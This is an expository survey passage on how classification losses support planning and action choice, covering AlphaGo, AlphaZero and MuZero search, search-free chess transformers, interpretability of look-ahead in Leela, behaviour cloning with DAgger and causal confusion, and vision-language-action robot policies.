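Wang and colleagues regard their results in *1000 Layer Networks for Self Supervised RL* (2025) as a second piece of evidence, after those of Farebrother and colleagues, that classification helps reinforcement learning to scale. Their evidence is less direct, because the main experiments changed the depth of the networks and kept the loss the same. A better test is whether programs with other losses also benefit from depth. According to a reader's online notes on the paper, two standard methods stopped improving or got worse beyond four layers, and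 depth also helped contrastive programs less when they learned only from recordings. But the standard methods, unlike the contrastive one, also train on targets that contain their own estimates, which might explain why they didn't benefit from the extra layers.

The robots in these experiments received positions and speeds directly, as at most a few hundred numbers, so the results don't show whether such deep networks would work from camera images. Somebody also has to choose the goal, because the classifier can estimate whether an action will lead to a shut drawer, but not whether shutting the drawer is worth the risk of breaking a glass inside. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to rewards that involve more than reaching a particular state.

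## Search and learned look-ahead in games

In board games, the rules give the exact result of every move and the program can see the whole board, so a planner doesn't need a learned world model. But there are too many possible games to search them all. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences. AlphaGo and its successors use a classifier to decide which few to consider.

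### How AlphaGo combined a classifier with search

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two neural networks to reduce the search. A policy network picks out a few promising moves in each position. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the program doesn't have to play every imagined game to the end.

The policy network was a classifier much like AlexNet. It took the 19 by 19 board as an image, passed it through 13 layers and ended in a softmax over the legal moves. The labels were the moves expert players chose in 30 million positions from an online Go server. On new positions it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network.

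Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of the network by having it play against its own earlier versions and rewarding it for wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games before each move. Earlier networks trained only to predict expert moves won about 11% against Pachi. So a network that evaluates a position once can beat a program that searches, although Pachi played only at the level of a strong amateur.

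Inside AlphaGo's search, however, the original classifier worked better than the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human players choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The search can find the best move if the classifier gives it a good list of candidates.

AlphaGo's value network learned to predict a game's winner by minimizing squared error. When it trained on complete human games, it memorized their results, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, reduced the error on new games to 0.234. Using its policy and value networks together with search, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

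### One step of the search

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of positions through many simulations, each of which follows a line of moves from the current position to one that isn't in the tree yet. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores the classifier's probability $P$, the number of simulations $N$ that have tried the move, and the average value $Q$ of the positions they reached. Each simulation picks the move with the highest total of value and bonus:

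$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which $c$ starts at 1.25 and rises only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. A move's bonus is large when the classifier gives the move a high probability, and it shrinks as more simulations include the move.

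Suppose a position has three legal moves, values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the program has run 16 simulations.

| Move | Probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Value $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The next simulation starts with B, then uses the same rule to choose the opponent's reply and each later move until it reaches a new position. The policy network assigns probabilities to the next moves from there, and the value network estimates the player's chance of winning at 0.31. The average for B falls to $(5 \times 0.55 + 0.31)/6 = 0.51$. Its total is now 0.73 and A's is 0.78, so the following simulation starts with A. After the last simulation, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

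A mistake by the classifier can prevent the search from trying a good move. If a move has a probability of 0.001, its bonus after 800 simulations is only about 0.04, and the search will never try it while another move has a value of 0.5. Programs of this kind therefore add random noise to the probabilities at the root of the tree during training.

### Search results as training labels

AlphaGo's classifier needed human games, but its successors generate their own training labels. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which starts from random weights and is given only the rules. It plays against itself, using search to choose each move, and a single network supplies both the move probabilities and the estimated value of the position.

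After each search, the program turns the visit counts into a label. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the formula:

$$w_a = N(s,a)^{1/\tau}, \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{w_a}{\sum_b w_b}$$

The label is each move's share of the visits when the temperature $\tau$ is 1. Suppose the search in the example continues to 800 simulations and B turns out to be the best move after all.

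| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Label $\pi$ | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 | +0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 | +0.05 |

The slopes are the network's probabilities minus the labels, as they were for the photograph of a drawer, so training raises the score of B and lowers the other two. The full loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

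where $v$ is the predicted result, $z$ is the real one (−1, 0 or 1), $p$ holds the network's move probabilities, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The middle term is cross-entropy. AlphaZero therefore uses a classification loss on every move without any human labels.

These labels are usually better than the network's initial policy because the search concentrates its visits on moves with high values. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that this holds only if the value estimates are accurate enough, and that these estimates are learned from much less information. Every move in a game gets its own policy label, but all the positions in the game share one result.

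AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, though it examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. This suggests that a learned network can guide a search very well, but the programs used different search methods and hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, learns a model instead. It has three parts:

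$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns recent board positions or video frames into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and an action, $g$ returns the next hidden state and a reward. From any hidden state, $f$ returns move probabilities and a value. The tree search is almost the same as AlphaZero's, but uses $g$ instead of the game's rules. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the real position, but in imagined positions it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves almost no probability.

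During training, the program runs five recorded actions through $g$ and compares its predictions with the rewards, the search's visit counts and the later results. The loss does not require the hidden state to match the real board or contain enough information to redraw the screen. The hidden state can therefore omit scenery that affects neither the score nor the choice of move.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also outscored the best earlier model-free program on 42 of 57 Atari games. More search during play helped more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving when its search time rose from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move, just as AlphaZero did with a perfect model. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero played Atari well even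 with one simulation, which amounts to using the move classifier alone.

Search also helped during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with Q-learning on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, keeping the network size and amount of training the same, the program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. This is fairly direct evidence that search supplies better training targets, though it comes from one game.

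MuZero's hidden states only have to support predictions about the score it trained on, so they may leave out information that matters under a new scoring rule. MuZero would probably need further training for the Frostbite test that Lake and colleagues proposed, even though it plans with a learned model.

### Grandmaster chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. "Amortized" means that the slow computation happens in advance, during training. To build their dataset, ChessBench, they took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, labelling all 15.3 billion moves would have taken one machine about 8,864 days.

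The largest network in "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one candidate move as input and predicts a distribution over 128 equal bins for the chance of winning. It is trained with HL-Gauss targets. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest average predicted chance of winning. It does not explicitly simulate the opponent's reply.

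Ruoss and colleagues compared this network with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained the same way. Each pair of programs played 400 games. The table gives their Elo ratings and their results on 10,000 puzzles that each require a whole sequence of correct moves. An Elo lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of the time.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
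|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero, value network | none | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, source of the labels | 50 ms per move | 2711 | 99.8 |

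Search added 566 points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. On the usual Elo formula, the versions with search would score about 96% and 98% against their own policy networks. But part of these gains comes from adding the value network as well. Compared with the value networks alone, search added 440 and 478 points. (A value network presumably has to evaluate the position after each legal move, which is already a one-move look-ahead using the rules.)

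Network quality mattered about as much as search. Leela's policy network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, and Leela's value network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero using 400 search simulations.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between the programs, because the others receive the history of the game while the transformer receives little more than the current position. The programs were also trained differently. The transformer can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, so the researchers added a check for this. It also sometimes plays aimlessly in completely winning positions because several moves fall in the highest bin. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice,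 so its play was not entirely free of search.

The network's best-known result is a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs on the same site was 2299. The difference may arise because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, and because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

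Memorization can't explain the model's strength, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The choice of loss function doesn't explain much either. Networks with 9 million parameters solved 82.0% of puzzles when trained with HL-Gauss, 80.6% with plain cross-entropy and 80.8% with squared error. This fits the evidence on value functions, where classification helped less when the targets were fixed.

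A cleaner test of search is to keep the network the same and change only how far ahead the program looks. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, trained an encoder on 5 million ChessBench positions to give similar features to positions with similar winning chances. Their program keeps the three most promising positions at each step of its search. Its estimated Elo was 2115 when it looked two moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) and 2593 when it looked six ahead. The gain of 478 points comes from the deeper search alone. The ratings come from games against weakened versions of Stockfish and aren't comparable with those in the table.

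### Whether the teacher did the planning

Every label in ChessBench summarizes a search by Stockfish, so the network's knowledge came from Stockfish. In that sense, it is reasonable to say that Stockfish did the planning and the network only learned the results. Ruoss and colleagues say that the method needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to do much better than that teacher, and their network finished 412 points behind Stockfish. No comparable teacher exists for a task like tidying a kitchen.

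However, the objection doesn't explain how the network evaluates a position that Stockfish never labelled. In 16 layers, the network has to approximate the result of a search. It might do this by recognizing patterns, such as an exposed king, or by working through some of the moves and replies. We can't tell which from its playing strength. But its playing strength partly resolves Darwiche's doubt about whether a function of manageable size could replace a model in demanding tasks. With 270 million parameters, the network plays chess very well, but not as well as the search it imitates.

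AlphaZero's labels come from its own search rather than an outside teacher. But that search still uses the rules to look ahead, so the network again learns from the results of explicit planning. A network that learned to plan without any search during training would be better evidence against the objection.

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone. Using probes, they could predict from its features where it would later push the boxes, and altering those features changed the route it took. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues traced the mechanism in a similar network and found components that extend possible paths forwards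 from the boxes and backwards from the targets. So a network can learn something like planning without a planner to copy. However, both networks process the same position several times before moving, which lets them build a plan gradually, and Sokoban is much simpler than most practical tasks.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela's policy network makes its choice in a single pass. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that it considers future moves, using puzzles with one clearly best line. They focused on the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which is the third move of the line. Leela's transformer keeps a separate list of features for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine particular squares. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe three experiments and repeat them:

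- Change the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favours the correct move. Then run the original position again, replacing one square's features with those from the changed position. Replacing the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move unusually strongly.
- Cut the link through which one part of the network passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. This single link often affected the choice more than all the other links in that part combined.
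- Train a probe to predict the third move from the network's features. It was right up to 90% of the time on puzzles that the network solved.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it runs a tree search, which would compare many lines of play. The puzzles also have a single best continuation, so they provide little evidence about what the network does in quieter positions.

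In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation in a newer Leela network. They trained simpler components to imitate each layer using a small number of active features, many of which had recognizable meanings, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They could then strengthen or remove a feature and measure how the move probabilities changed.

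In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. The mate works because a bishop supports the queen and Black's rook doesn't defend h7. The network gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave another capture. When Lin and colleagues altered the features so that the rook appeared to defend h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%, as it should if the network takes the defence into account. When they removed the feature for an apparently unrelated white pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence.

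Across many positions, the two most probable moves shared only about 7% of their most important features, so the network seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, along mostly separate paths. This resembles comparing alternatives, but separate paths are not evidence that the network computes several moves ahead on either one. The detailed explanation is also based on a few positions in one network. A program with the rules and a one-move search would have found the checkmate.

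### Correct solutions that the network doesn't play

Sandmann and colleagues found a more systematic version of this failure in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied the network's final move-selection stage to the features from earlier layers to see what move it would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one.

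They collected 8,648 such puzzles using Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficult puzzles. They also kept only puzzles where the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves had been played, so it could clearly follow the winning line. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

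The look-ahead still seemed to work. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and the same link between squares affected the choice of move. In one puzzle with checkmate in two moves, cutting the link reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead supported the right move, but other influences outweighed it.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play. To test this, they found the direction in the network's features that made it respond more strongly to the opponent's threats, and shifted the features the opposite way near the end of the network. This steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the proportion solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved. Steering in random directions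 helped far less.

They also checked whether the training objective favoured the network's behaviour. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training labels gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the objective would have favoured the solution if these positions had come up in training. A preference for safety that usually helps in ordinary games probably carried over to unusual positions where it does harm.

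The steering result is strong evidence that a bias toward safe moves affects the network's choice, but weaker evidence that the network had worked out and then rejected every recovered solution. The same steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Since chess puzzles often reward sacrifices, steering toward riskier moves would help even where the network hadn't found the answer. Some middle layers may also have picked the right move because they favor checks and captures. Among forgotten puzzles where the look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer, cutting the one link dropped that move from first place in 29.9% of cases. Other links may carry the same information, so this doesn't show how many of the solutions depended on look-ahead.

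Even so, the result limits what one can infer from finding a planning mechanism inside a network. Interventions can show that the mechanism influences the output, but predicting behaviour also requires knowing how strong that influence is relative to others, including in unusual situations. Someone who knew only about Leela's look-ahead would expect it to play a checkmate in two moves that it had already found, and would sometimes be wrong. Likewise, a network that gives the wrong answer may still have computed the right one. Leela's value network rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles. With enough search, the complete program uses such evaluations to find the solution, although the search takes longer because the policy network gives the correct move a low probability.

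## Choosing actions by copying examples

AlphaGo's first policy network learned Go by predicting which move an expert would make. The same method, called behaviour cloning, also works outside games. Engineers record what an expert does in each situation, then train a network with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label. Most of the robot policies in the encoder comparisons were trained this way. Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to use classification to choose actions, and it dates back to at least 1964.

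### What copying needs and what it leaves out

Suppose people operate the robot by remote control and fetch the cup from the drawer a few hundred times, while a computer records the camera image $s_i$ and the chosen action $a_i$ at each moment. If the options are pull, push, reach and grasp, training minimizes the usual cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The policy learns to give "pull" a high probability when the drawer is shut and "reach" a high probability when it is open. For continuous movements, engineers can use squared error or flow matching instead of a classification loss, but the expert still supplies the correct answers.

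This training involves no rewards, no predictions of what a pull will do and no comparison of alternatives. The demonstrators knew that the cup was in the drawer and that they had to open the drawer first. The policy can carry out their plan without representing the plan or its purpose.

Copying examples is simple, but the resulting policy may not adapt when the situation changes. If somebody moves the cup from the drawer to a shelf, the policy may keep opening the drawer, while a planner with a good model can look for a new sequence of actions. A new goal usually requires new demonstrations, unless the policy was trained on many different goals, with the goal as an input. Failed attempts are of little use as training examples because their actions are bad labels. The loss doesn't reward the policy for doing better than the expert.

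### How small mistakes grow

A policy can predict the expert's actions very accurately and still act badly, because the robot's actions affect what its camera sees next. A classifier's mistake, by contrast, doesn't change the photograph. If the robot pulls a drawer at a slight angle, the drawer may jam in a position that appears in none of the demonstrations. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to an even less familiar situation.

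Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the policy's error rate in predicting the expert's action, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. The policy's total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the policy is right 99.9% of the time in the expert's situations but may cost up to 10 more than the expert. The actual cost depends on when the mistakes happen and what follows them. Here are three possibilities for an expert whose own cost is zero:

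| When mistakes happen | What follows a mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | The policy recovers at the next step | 0.1 |
| Equally likely at every step | Every later step costs 1 | 4.9 |
| Only at the first step | Every later step costs 1 | 10 |

The last row reaches the bound exactly. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a rate of 0.1 at the first step and zero afterwards, so one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and has a total cost of 100. All three policies would have the same accuracy on new demonstrations from the same expert.

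Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It collects labels in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the training data.
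4. Train a new policy on all the data, and repeat from step 2.

For the best policy that this process produces, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. The last term stays bounded as the task gets longer. If $u = 1$, the term that grows with $T$ is 0.1 in the example, compared with 10 for plain copying.

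The comparison of 0.1 with 10 overstates DAgger's advantage, though, because the two error rates apply to different situations. An error rate of 0.001 may be harder to achieve in the more varied situations the learner encounters. The bounded term could easily exceed 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. The proof also assumes enough rounds of training and a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

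DAgger worked well in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a human expert showed how to steer around a track that floats in space. A policy that only copied the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because nearly all of them showed the same good driving. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A policy that only copied the planner often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get unstuck. DAgger collected those examples when the learner got stuck.

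DAgger needs an expert who can label the situations that the learner's actions lead to. A planning program can do this easily, but people find it harder to say how they would have steered when they weren't driving. Collecting the labels can also be dangerous, because a partly trained model has to drive the car, sometimes near pedestrians.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

For years, the $T^2$ bound seemed to show that copying from recordings was much worse than DAgger for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this conclusion is often too pessimistic. Their analysis starts from the number of demonstrations, $n$, instead of the error per step.

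Foster and colleagues use log-loss in their analysis, the same cross-entropy as above. Just as token losses add up to the loss for a whole text, the losses for single actions add up to the loss for a whole run, so log-loss measures how well the policy fits whole runs. They prove that, under certain conditions, the proportion of runs in which the policy ever departs from the expert has an upper bound that shrinks as $1/n$, however long the runs are. The policy and the expert are in the same situations until the first departure, so this proportion is the same whether the policy or the expert is acting.

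A run that goes wrong can lose at most the total available reward, $R$. This gives the bound

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network could represent, and the bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the lost reward grows linearly. To keep the lost reward below a fixed amount, a task twice as long requires twice as many demonstrations, where the older analysis called for four times as many. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, its length doesn't matter at all.

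This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. If we know only that a policy's error rate is 0.001 per step, its total cost may still be 10. The new result is that training with log-loss makes such failures rare with fewer demonstrations than people had thought necessary.

The result has three main conditions:

- The network can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The expert always takes the same action in the same situation.
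- The policy uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern policies do.

Under these conditions, asking the expert for more labels can't improve the general guarantee, although Foster and colleagues construct special cases in which it helps enormously. Quadratic growth can return if any of the conditions fails. If the expert's actions vary at random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even for methods like DAgger.

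Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy expert networks of the same design. In a walking simulation and the Atari game BeamRider, with total reward kept on the same scale, the copies did not lose significantly more reward on longer tasks. They did make more mistakes on longer sequences in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex to handle longer sequences.

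People who demonstrate tasks for robots probably don't meet the conditions, because they vary their movements and often know things the cameras don't show. The kart experiment didn't meet them either. Its policy was a linear function of a tiny image, trained with squared error, and could hardly have reproduced human steering exactly. So it is not surprising that copying failed there but worked in the newer experiments.

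### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy trained by copying can also learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light instead of from the pedestrian who made the driver brake.

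Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames out of every 200, and a light in each image shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of those 200 frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99% accurate. But a car that follows this rule will never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on.

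This is another form of the umbrella problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light, much as clouds caused both the rain and the umbrellas. A related problem can arise even without the light when a policy receives several past frames. The policy can often infer the previous action from them and repeat it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem.

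More information can therefore make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which two networks of the same design learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One also received the car's recent path.

| Input | Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and recent path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
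| Image only | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the extra information predicted the expert better but crashed almost twice as often. The number of collisions varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55), so this comparison would be weak evidence on its own. But de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the inputs in several simpler tasks, including Atari games. The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations or failed completely, even though their error on new demonstrations was close to zero.

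In principle, a network that can learn the driver's real rule should eventually use it, because relying on the light gives the wrong action at the start of every stop. But those frames are rare and the shortcut is easy to learn. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. To find the right subset, they either ask the expert about situations where versions of the network disagree, or try the versions and compare their rewards. They report needing far fewer expert labels than DAgger. Both ways of finding the subset need information that the recordings don't contain, such as how the expert reacts when the light is off and a pedestrian is in the road.

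### Vision-language-action models

Some copying systems begin with a network that already handles images and text. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) called such a system a vision-language-action model, or VLA. They took models that answer questions about pictures and trained them to also answer questions about what a robot should do to carry out an instruction.

RT-2 outputs a string of eight whole numbers. Six describe how the hand should move and rotate, one sets the gripper, and one indicates whether the task is finished. The range of each continuous quantity is divided into 256 bins, and each bin has its own token, so the model chooses movements the same way it chooses words. While RT-2 learned from robot demonstrations, it also kept training on images and text from the web, which helped it handle new situations better than training on robot data alone did.

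Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2 could put an object on a particular number or icon, and pick out a rock as an improvised hammer, although the robot data contained no such commands. But its physical skills stayed within the range of the demonstrations. Web training seems to have helped it decide which object to move and where, while it learned how to move by copying.

RT-2 was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions per second, and a version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. Many later systems produce a "chunk" of continuous movements at once. π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, does this with flow matching. In one setup, it predicts 32 steps in ten rounds of noise removal, and the robot carries out 24 of them before the model predicts again from new observations. In RT-2's format, 32 steps would take 256 tokens. Continuous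 output avoids the delay of generating those tokens and the limited precision of bins.

Chunks also reduce the number of decisions. A task of 240 steps takes only ten decisions, which gives the policy fewer chances to drift from the demonstrations. But if the cup slips early in a chunk, the robot won't react until the chunk ends.

Continuous output isn't always clearly better. *Juno* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists success rates on 24 kitchen tasks for four policies based on the Qwen3 model. The policy named after the FAST tokenizer had the lowest, 39.0%, but the others were not far ahead, at 43.9% to 48.8%. The comparison was not designed to isolate the output format. With the move to flow matching, many current robot policies no longer choose movements with a classification loss, although they still start from models that learned to predict text with one.

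### Learning from trial and error

Reinforcement learning addresses two weaknesses of copying, because the policy practices in the situations its own actions create and can improve on the demonstrations. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) tested this in simulation, starting from a policy that had learned from one demonstration per task. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on LIBERO's long tasks from about 17% to about 92%. In simulation, it is easy to run many attempts and a program can check whether each one succeeded, but neither is true in a real kitchen.

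Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6 (2025), a system for physical robots, learns from demonstrations, from corrections that people make while the robot is working, and from its own attempts, which a learned value function scores. The corrections serve much the same purpose as DAgger's labels. The company reported that this training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

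A policy can also learn by copying its own attempts. The RoboCat policy (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) receives a photograph of the goal as an input. Every attempt reaches its own final image, so an attempt that fails at one goal can serve as a demonstration of another. Some of the data also requires a success classifier to detect whether an attempt achieved the intended task. RoboCat's own attempts then became part of the training data for its next version.

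### Adding future prediction to a copied policy

Demonstration videos also show what happened after each action, but plain copying doesn't use that information. RoboCat learned to predict actions and also the image tokens five steps ahead, and Bousmalis and colleagues found that this improved its performance. In 2026, many researchers tested the same idea on VLAs.

*Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) is a fairly direct test. The researchers started from π0.5 and attached a second network that predicts future video from the policy's features. They trained on the sum of two losses:

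$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \lambda L_{\text{video}}$$

Both losses are squared errors for flow matching. The video loss updates the shared features, but not the part of the policy that turns features into movements. After training, the researchers remove the video network, so the robot runs the same kind of policy as before.

With matched training and testing, success on four tasks with a real robot rose from 42.50% to 61.25%, or from 34 to 49 successes in 80 attempts per policy. Random variation between attempts alone would rarely produce a difference this large. In simulation, average success on RoboTwin was 71.18%, compared with 58.33% for π0.5, but the π0.5 figure is a published result that the researchers did not reproduce.

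A video network that started from random weights worked about as well as one already trained to generate video. With the smaller of two designs, the random start was better (71.18% against 68.04%), and with the larger it was slightly worse (67.44% against 69.01%). The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on what the network learned from other videos.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more specific test. Their system, Juno, adds features from a small LeWorldModel-type world model to a VLA, along with a branch that learns to predict future features. They removed only the prediction loss and kept the added parts. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) removed its whole world model but kept the same training data. The table gives success rates in percent.

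| Policy and test | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four real tasks | 42.50 | 61.25 |
| π0.5, LIBERO Plus (simulated) | 84.66 | 85.15 |
| Juno, SimplerEnv (simulated) | 60.8 | 68.5 |
| PLaW-VLA, easier benchmark | 96.05 | 97.40 |
| PLaW-VLA, harder benchmark | 65.49 | 72.70 |

Prediction helped in every row, but much less where the policy was already doing well. Without the prediction loss, Juno did no better than the VLA it was built on, which succeeded 60.9% of the time, so the added parts alone don't explain the gain. Prediction also seems to help with navigation. In *FutureNav* (2026), a policy trained only on actions reached its destination 50.1% of the time, and adding any one of the predictive objectives improved it.

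Prediction can also make a policy worse. When Zhu and colleagues kept Juno's predictive branch but removed the world model's features of the current image, the success rate fell to 53.9%, below that of the original VLA. A policy may also learn to predict the future without making much use of the predictions when it generates actions. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports this problem and adds layers to convert the predictive information into a more usable form.

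These policies still don't plan in the sense of comparing the results of different actions. They learn to predict what followed the demonstrator's choice, and when they act, they produce one movement without checking alternatives. Learning to predict gives them better features, especially for representing how things move.

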